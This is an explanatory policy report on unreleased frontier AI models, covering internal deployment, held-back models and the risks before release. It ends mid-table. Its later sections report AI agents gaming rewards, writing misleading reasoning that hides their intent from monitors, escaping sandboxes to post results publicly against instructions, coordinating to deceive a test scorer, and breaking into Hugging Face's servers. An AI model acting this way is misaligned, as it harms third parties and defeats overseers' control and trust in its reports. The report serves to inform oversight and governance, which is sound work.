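# Governing stockpiles of trained but undeployed frontier AI models

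## What is a trained but undeployed model?

A trained but undeployed model is a working artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has not made available to anyone outside the organization. This report concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI in China. Some of their undeployed models are products due for release soon. The companies keep others internal because they consider them too dangerous to sell or never intended to sell them.

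A stockpile is all the unreleased models that one company or government keeps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the rules for frontier AI mostly cover systems offered to outside users, but a company can use a model for high-stakes work without releasing it. "Undeployed" can mean either that no outsider has access to a model or that nobody is running it, and many models meet only one of these conditions.

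### From training run to file

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training sets the weights by having the network make a prediction about an example, such as which word comes next, then measuring the error and adjusting them slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the weights encode grammar, chemistry, programming and much else.

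The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, developers train the network for weeks or months on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which encodes broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, developers fine-tune the weights on smaller, chosen sets of examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and test as they go until the model behaves as they want. They also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

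Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A checkpoint from late in the run is a usable model. From a checkpoint, a team can fine-tune a variant for coding or medicine at a small fraction of the original cost. It can also distil a smaller model by training it on a larger model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. So one expensive run produces many related models, and customers may only ever use one or two of them.

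It is hard to tell from outside how many models developers train but never release, though spending gives a hint. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly 10 percent going to the final training runs of released models. The corresponding estimates are 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings had just disclosed their spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Because the estimates don't separate these uses, they are consistent with a great many unreleased models but can't be used to count them.

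### Keeping a model and running one

A trained model is a file whose size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, commonly two. At two bytes each, one trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive.

Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish parameter counts, so the example here is an open model. In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which it describes as the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The chipmaker AMD (2026) counted about 2.78 trillion parameters in a file of 1.56 terabytes. The file would have been 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, but Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits (half a byte) each, which saves most of the space at some loss of precision.

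Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes much more hardware than storing it. AMD's engineers loaded Kimi K3 onto eight graphics processors with a combined total of about 2.5 terabytes of fast memory, and the weights filled two thirds of it. The model uses only about 103 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word), but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in memory.

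Eight processors make one server, which a mid-sized company could buy or rent, whereas pre-training takes tens of thousands of chips. Serving millions of customers or running thousands of copies at once, like pre-training, requires a data centre.

### Stored, used or released

A developer may leave a trained model in storage, use it for real work inside the company (internal use), release it to selected outside partners (limited release), or release it to the public. In a public release, the company can sell access while keeping the weights on its own machines, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Only publishing the weights gives outsiders the file, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

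The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "deployment" for making a system available for its intended use, inside or outside the company, and "release" for giving other people access to the model. By these definitions, a model that only the company's engineers use is deployed but unreleased. People who call it "undeployed" mean only that the public cannot access it, but readers may think it is unused. Unused models and models in internal use need different precautions. An unused model can do nothing until someone starts or steals it, whereas a model in internal use is already acting, sometimes with permission to change the company's code.

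### Two definitions of internal deployment

The literature usually calls internal use "internal deployment", but researchers disagree about what the term covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper also require this exclusivity, and add that the system must be functioning and performing tasks, which rules out tools still under construction.

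In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) drop the word "exclusively", so a model can count as internally deployed even if the public can also buy it. It counts when its developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the company's research, development or operating infrastructure. These tasks include AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. The definitions differ on particular cases as follows.

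| Case | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-only model that writes training code | Yes | Yes |
| Publicly sold model that also writes the developer's training code | No, unless the in-house set-up counts as a separate system | Yes |
| Staff-only model that drafts marketing copy | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint on a drive that nobody is running | Only if "available" includes a file that staff could load | No |

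Charnock and colleagues' definition is better for addressing concerns about what a model does inside the company. A model that rewrites the training pipeline can do the same damage whether or not customers also use it. The exclusive test would stop covering that model on the day of its launch, even if its use inside the company stayed the same. But the two definitions differ less than they seem to, because Stix and colleagues refer to systems and count prompts and connected databases as parts of a system. A public model connected to a company's private code might therefore qualify as a separate system that only staff can use.

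The exclusive test does cover secrecy, which the privileged-task test leaves out. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that models only the developer can access carry their own risks, chiefly that outsiders cannot judge how capable the newest ones are or what a thief could do with them. They propose calling these "unreleased models" and discussing them separately. This seems clearer, since "unreleased" then describes who has access and "internal use" describes what the model is doing.

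It leaves a gap, however. They expect that unreleased models, once in use, will very likely do privileged work, so reports on internal deployment would cover them. Those reports would not cover an unreleased model that nobody is running. The choice of words also matters in practice, because *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment at all.

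### Five kinds of unreleased model

The most familiar undeployed models are those awaiting release. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) says the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies while staff test and refine them. Much of this delay is for safety work, and few people would want it shorter.

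To outsiders, a model withheld as dangerous may look exactly like one awaiting release. Both may be finished, available to staff and without a launch date. OpenAI kept its speech-generation model, Voice Engine, internal for over a year, which Stix and colleagues commend as caution. The two cases differ in the developer's reason for holding the model, and that reason can change in a week.

Undeployed models also include research prototypes and in-house tools that were never meant for customers. Meta used a model called TestGen-LLM on the software of Instagram and Facebook and, as far as Stix and colleagues could tell, nowhere else. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says its only goal and only product is a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will keep every model it trains before reaching that goal in-house.

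The boundary between this category and models awaiting release is also unclear. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as experimental and unreleased, but AI Frontiers wrote at the time that it would not come out for months, which suggests it was awaiting release.

After releasing a model, a company can still hold an undeployed variant built on the same pre-training but without refusal training. Researchers call such variants "helpful-only" models. They comply with every request, including harmful ones that the released model would refuse, and companies keep them from the public to prevent misuse. Stix and colleagues describe experimenting with these models as ordinary industry practice.

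Retired models fit the category only loosely, since the public once had access to them. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 20 model versions as retired, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so requests to them on the company's own platforms fail. Their weights still exist, and in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model in significant internal use after the commitment was made, for at least as long as the company exists.

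Anthropic describes storing a retired model's weights as a small, low-cost step, while the cost of keeping models available to customers grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Weights can be stored on a drive, but serving a model takes a rack of servers. Retirement does not always end customer access. Claude Opus 3 stayed open to paying users after Anthropic retired it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

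Companies also have early checkpoints, failed runs and experimental variants that no one has got round to deleting. The number of models a company holds is rarely public, but in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models.

### How well the word "stockpile" fits

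"Stockpile" suggests warheads, and AI policy has borrowed a good deal from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same objections to the analogy recur: software is intangible and hard to monitor, it develops very fast, private companies lead the work, and there is no agreement on the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

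Stored models are hard to count, partly because they can be copied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone who obtains weights can copy and distribute them without the physical limits that apply to fissile material. Unlike a state that loses a warhead, a developer whose weights leak still has all its copies and may not notice the leak. Counting copies is therefore pointless, and deleting one does not show whether others remain. Counting distinct models is also difficult because, as Kwon and Casper observe, companies can keep fine-tuning their internal models without ever fixing a version.

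*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, but finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing the model's weights. Once weights are published, a person with moderate skill can use them without repeating the enormous computation that produced them.

Unlike nuclear warheads, which need upkeep and whose tritium halves about every twelve years, model weights stay exact indefinitely if someone recopies the file occasionally. A stored model can also become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, and a developer can apply both to old weights. A stored model still tends to fall behind newer ones, so a model that alarmed its developers when they stored it may be unremarkable two years later.

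Weights are less dangerous than a warhead in one respect, because they do nothing without chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that to automate research that a future treaty might forbid, a violator would usually need both the weights of a capable model and chips that nobody is monitoring. Plutonium also needs a bomb built around it, but chips are a commercial product with many lawful uses. Eight processors were enough to run Kimi K3, so a shortage of chips would limit how many copies a thief could run far more than it would prevent the thief from running one.

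The word "stockpile" also implies that someone is saving the models for later, which is true of a model awaiting launch but not of a failed experiment. It is still useful as a collective name. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where two technologies differ, because the differences show which policies will not carry over. In this case, the differences count against any policy that treats a stockpile as a quantity that can be measured or cut by a third.

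## Which models have been held back, and why?

Nearly all public information about unreleased frontier models concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of it comes from the companies' own announcements. Outside testers have checked some of the claims, and unnamed insiders have given journalists a more alarming account. The best documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because some outsiders could test it even though the public could not buy it.

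### Claude Mythos Preview

The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos model on 26 March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had exposed a draft blog post about it. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of early customers, and called it the most capable it had built. On 7 April the company announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It instead gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, which includes Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune.

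Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page presents early access as a head start for defenders. The company still published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

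The limited release soon grew. Amazon's cloud service offered the model to an approved list of organizations, on terms given in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organizations. That brought the total to around 200. Access control was imperfect even before the expansion. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in the month of the launch, cites reports that unauthorised users had got into Mythos.

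In June Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but more of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Based on Anthropic's August risk report, the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that the company held the model back from general release until those safeguards were ready. Anthropic now sells access to the heavily filtered version and restricts the lightly filtered one to vetted partners.

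Outside tests have given mixed results on how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Within weeks of its announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 reached "a similar level of performance" on its cyber tests, according to Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*. If so, Anthropic was withholding a capability the public could already get from a competitor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, disagrees. It says both models scored close to the maximum on many of the early tests, which could hide a real difference, and that newer, harder tests show Mythos Preview to be much better at developing exploits.

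Epoch AI's argument is stronger, because a test on which both models score near the maximum cannot separate them. A measurement outside cybersecurity also points to a large jump. The Decoder reported that METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to exceed 16 hours, the longest its tests can reliably measure.

### Astra

OpenAI delayed its forthcoming model Astra because of a threshold in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published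 on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra.

OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security rules, including isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

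By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several delays. The company had stopped certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

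The model came out as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not given a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay. As with Mythos, the public got a filtered version. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that this group includes the US government. The government also reviewed Astra before release, under a voluntary arrangement whose details neither side has published. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to explain the process to Fortune.

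OpenAI's concern went beyond misuse. *Path to Astra* says a model can also cause harm by taking unauthorised actions that no user asked for, both during internal development and after release. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

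### Models built for research

Anthropic has at least one model that it uses heavily and does not plan to release. Its risk report of 14 August 2026 calls it "Model 2" and describes it as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Staff use it for coding, for long tasks carried out by AI agents and for generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the "exploratory versions" it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A second internal model, Model 1, is about as capable as Mythos, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely inside or outside the company.

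Some unreleased models have become known through their mathematical work. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) describes an attempt by an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a function (the inputs at which it equals zero) that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The attempt failed, but Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the work.

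By late November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis itself, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. It is unclear whether this was the same version as in August, or whether either was Model 2.

OpenAI has a similar case. On 8 September, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, notes that the company used an unreleased model. OpenAI therefore had another model in use within days of releasing Astra.

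These proofs are unusually good evidence, because a mathematician can check them without access to the model that produced them. But they cover one field, and they don't show how a public model would have done with the same computing time and expert guidance.

### What insiders told Axios

Mills's report, published on 24 November 2026, contains the broadest claims about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models "far more powerful" than anything either company had released. They said these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to Mills, the models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field, but recent advances have shocked researchers.

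The sources gave two technical reasons for the loss of control. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to collect the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. Second, developers monitor models by reading the step-by-step reasoning the models write before acting, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes omit their real reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

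Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. In one version of this idea, summarised in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, outsiders would get only products built on the models for business, science or mathematics.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

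Two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind, and neither reply, as Mills gives it, disputes that the models exist or are more capable. The mathematical results also fit the claim. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves, and frightened employees have more reason to call a journalist than calmer colleagues do. "Far more powerful" also has no number attached, and the few numbers available are smaller than the phrase suggests.

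### How far ahead the internal models are

The gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one can be measured in time or in ability. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders focus on time. They estimate that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, a month more than Stix and colleagues' figure. They also estimate that OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months. They think companies have since become much quicker to release models, because those that delay lose ground to competitors. Overall, they guess that working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

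The dates for Mythos come mostly from Anthropic. Buck and Anders note that Anthropic published test results one month after internal use began, which means internal use began in early March 2026. The public could buy Fable 5 in June, so the delay was about three months, although Fable 5 was an updated model with heavier filtering.

Model 2 is the only held-back model with published figures comparing its ability with another model's. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading of the August document, that Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 1.5 points on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress at the usual rate. Because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, this was also roughly the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models that summer. The gap is larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model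 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates Model 2's ability because Anthropic trained it for a narrower purpose.

| Comparison | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, end of pre-training to release | About 7 months | Outside researchers' estimate |
| o1, first known work to release | About 10 months | Outside researchers' estimate |
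| Mythos Preview in internal use to Fable 5 on sale | About 3 months | Mainly company dates |
| Model 2 against Mythos 5, general index | About 1 month | Company test |
| Model 2 against Mythos 5, substituting for researchers | 12.5 percentage points | Company test |

A difference of a few points on the researcher test may mean little, because the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer show improvements.

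Anthropic's August figures and what Mills's sources said in November could both be right. The risk report covers events only up to 15 July, and at the present pace of development much could have changed in the next four months. If so, the gap widened considerably during the autumn, but no published measurement confirms that.

Withholding a model probably gives defenders months to prepare before others can match it, and perhaps only weeks if a rival company is about to release something similar. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That figure compares released models, so the lag behind an unreleased one would be longer.

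### Google, Meta, China and governments

There is much less evidence about other developers. In August 2025, AI Frontiers described an internal-only coding assistant at Google, trained on the company's private data. This shows that Google reserves some tools for internal use, but not that it has a general model well ahead of its public ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Meta has reported that models got out of their restricted environments during internal testing, but this is little evidence of how capable those models are.

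There is no comparable public account of what Chinese developers hold back. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but it can only compare models it knows about, so its estimate can't show whether any Chinese company has a much better model in-house.

Governments are known to have tested and used company models, but there is no public evidence that any government has trained its own frontier model and held it back. A secret programme would be unlikely to leave such evidence.

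### Why companies hold models back

Testing is the most common reason for holding back a model, and it explains part of the delay for almost every one. A delay for testing should end once the tests are finished. Anthropic was testing Mythos with early customers when the leak exposed it, and OpenAI spent August testing Astra's safeguards.

Fear of misuse can hold models back for longer. It is the stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview and Astra's strongest cyber functions. The evidence for this concern is fairly good, because outside testers confirmed that Mythos Preview had serious cyber abilities. But both companies dealt with the danger by releasing a filtered version within a few months, and neither has permanently withheld a whole model for this reason.

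Security is a separate concern because it also limits what staff may do. The two clear examples are OpenAI's pause on some internal Astra work and Anthropic's delay to pre-training, both based on company statements. The insiders who spoke to Mills raised a stronger form of this concern, saying that the companies cannot reliably control the models at all.

There is little sign that serving costs have kept any model off the market. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, from a site that sells tools for Claude users, lists partner prices of $25 and $125, presumably per million tokens of input and output. Customers complained about cost after the first Fable and Mythos releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), but Anthropic responded with updated versions and kept selling.

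A developer may also hold back a model to gain an advantage in its own research, but this motive is harder to establish because no company is likely to give it as a reason. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors. Model 2 fits this description best. It does better than Mythos 5 on the researcher test, and only staff can use it, which they do heavily. Mowshowitz lists danger, specialisation and concern about accelerating others as possible reasons for keeping it internal. Anthropic's explanation that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions may be true, but the company would still gain the research advantage.

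Secrecy from competitors is an overlapping reason to hold a model back, but it protects the method more than the model. OpenAI's long silence about o1 is the clearest case. Buck and Anders recall that the company was secretive about how it trained models to reason, a technique its rivals later adopted. Withholding a model also stops competitors from distilling it, because they cannot query it to collect transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts distillation as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and brings a real improvement in high-risk skills.

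Financial incentives mostly favour release. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and OpenAI regards cyber defence as an important source of revenue. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release too much. But Buck and Anders expect that a company well ahead of its rivals, perhaps because its own models were speeding up its research, would feel less commercial pressure to release anything, and that the gap between its internal and public models would then grow.

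## What harm can a model do before release?

A powerful AI model can hurt people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Developers' safety policies have concentrated on testing a model shortly before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer.

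METR still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent a good deal of misuse by customers. But it wants developers to start earlier, by forecasting a model's abilities before training it and testing for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It also asks them to tighten security and publish how they handle unreleased models.

Two other harms can build up before release. A company may secretly use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or it may suddenly release a model that nobody outside the company has prepared for.

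### Theft of the weights

A model can be stolen even when nobody is running it. METR points out that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, and the risks of public access by withdrawing the model. The risk of theft, however, lasts as long as the weights exist. A thief has to run the model to do damage, but can do that on private hardware, unmonitored.

Stolen weights also lack some of the protections around a released model. The classifiers that block dangerous requests are separate software, so a thief who copied the weights behind Anthropic's public Fable 5 would also have the restricted Mythos 5. A stolen helpful-only model would not even refuse requests.

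The evidence here concerns opportunities for theft more than completed thefts. Unauthorised users got into Mythos, and a leak exposed access to dozens of xAI's internal models, but in both cases outsiders could only query the models and did not hold the files. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached credentials for some of its cloud services. OpenAI does not list model weights among the things they took. Still, if a company's own agents can take control of a research cluster, a capable human intruder presumably could too.

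### Misuse by insiders

An insider has to run a model to misuse it, so an idle model does no harm until someone with permission loads it. METR suggests that employees might do this for ideological or practical reasons. It adds that society probably does not want a few people secretly deciding how to use very powerful systems.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, extends this worry from a single employee to the whole company. It describes a developer that automates its research with its own models, pulls far ahead and gathers economic and political power without outsiders noticing. Regulators, competitors and the press usually act as checks on a powerful company, but they cannot respond to something they do not know about. Stix and colleagues think that, in the worst case, a small group could use such systems to undermine democratic institutions.

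The seriousness of this risk depends mainly on how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. A one-month lead would give the company little help in seizing power. The published figures for the summer of 2026 suggest a lead of about that size, but employees who spoke to Axios in November described a much larger one. The risk also depends on how many people would have to cooperate. Abuses of power have usually needed many willing helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, and AI agents could replace some of them.

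Documents about the July incident show how easily insiders can get a model without its safeguards. OpenAI routinely turns off its cybersecurity filters to measure what a model can do. It also gave outside investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these filters, because the filters interfered with their analysis. Both decisions had good reasons, but they show that the filters restrict customers and not the company. OpenAI also says that only a small number of its staff used the research prototype behind the July attack. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it also reduces the number who might notice misuse.

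### Harmful action by the model itself

A model can act only while it is running, but this includes training runs and safety tests, even if the company isn't using the model for useful work. This danger was largely a forecast when METR published its argument, but it now has the best evidence of the five.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an early case involving a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring. They asked it to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's own instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then posted the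 results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the method and used it to set a series of records.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. The existing pre-release tests had missed these failures, so METR's advice to test earlier would help only if the tests resembled real use. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and its answer is to let a few people use a model under close watch before many do. This is compatible with METR's recommendation, but it means accepting some risk to find the risks that tests miss.

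Other developers besides OpenAI have had such incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model still in development had hacked another organization's system during outside testing, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The model had internet access because the testing company had set up the environment wrongly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The count shows that the behaviour is widespread, but not how often it occurs per hour of use.

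### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. An agent is a model with software tools that let it carry out many steps by itself.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to build a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its products for hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

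Most of the agents in the attack were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report describes the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it could not reach. It left the note in an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this around that time.

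On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and fixed the flaws it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

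Agents set up a new board on 8 July and again found a way to reach the internet. On 10 July one found 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. From 11 to 13 July the agents used exposed credentials together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on dozens of its servers, download four private code repositories and gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

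*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

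Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe, because it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert about unusual activity led staff to stop the test. Staff connected the takeover to the break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

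OpenAI shut down the prototype and related models by 23 July and secured their weights. Even in an emergency, it took the company until 29 July to identify another checkpoint from the same family, which it then shut down too.

### What the two investigations found

OpenAI and the outside researchers both published their reports on 26 August (37 and 91 pages respectively, according to Fortune, 2026). The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis.

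OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to training. It found that cheating to collect rewards and attempts to probe systems outside the task both increased during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Some of those attempts earned rewards, which made further attempts more likely.

The test made things worse, because many of its tasks may be impossible. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The prototype seldom gave up, and agents that OpenAI had allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

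OpenAI also found that the automated monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests, although it had protections for customers and monitored much of its staff's use of coding agents. It estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test it built afterwards, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

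That last result suggests that a model can be more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands, because developers remove protections to test it. The figure comes from OpenAI's own early experiments, and the true difference may be smaller, but even a tenfold difference would support the same conclusion.

Wijk and colleagues focus on how the agents worked together. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they divided up the work of deceiving the scorer. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, and some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task to gather information for the others. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the effort gained them nothing.

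Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or wrong, but most of them joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part. OpenAI found some that refused and a few that tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The two accounts agree on the main events but not on everything.

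| | Company report | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
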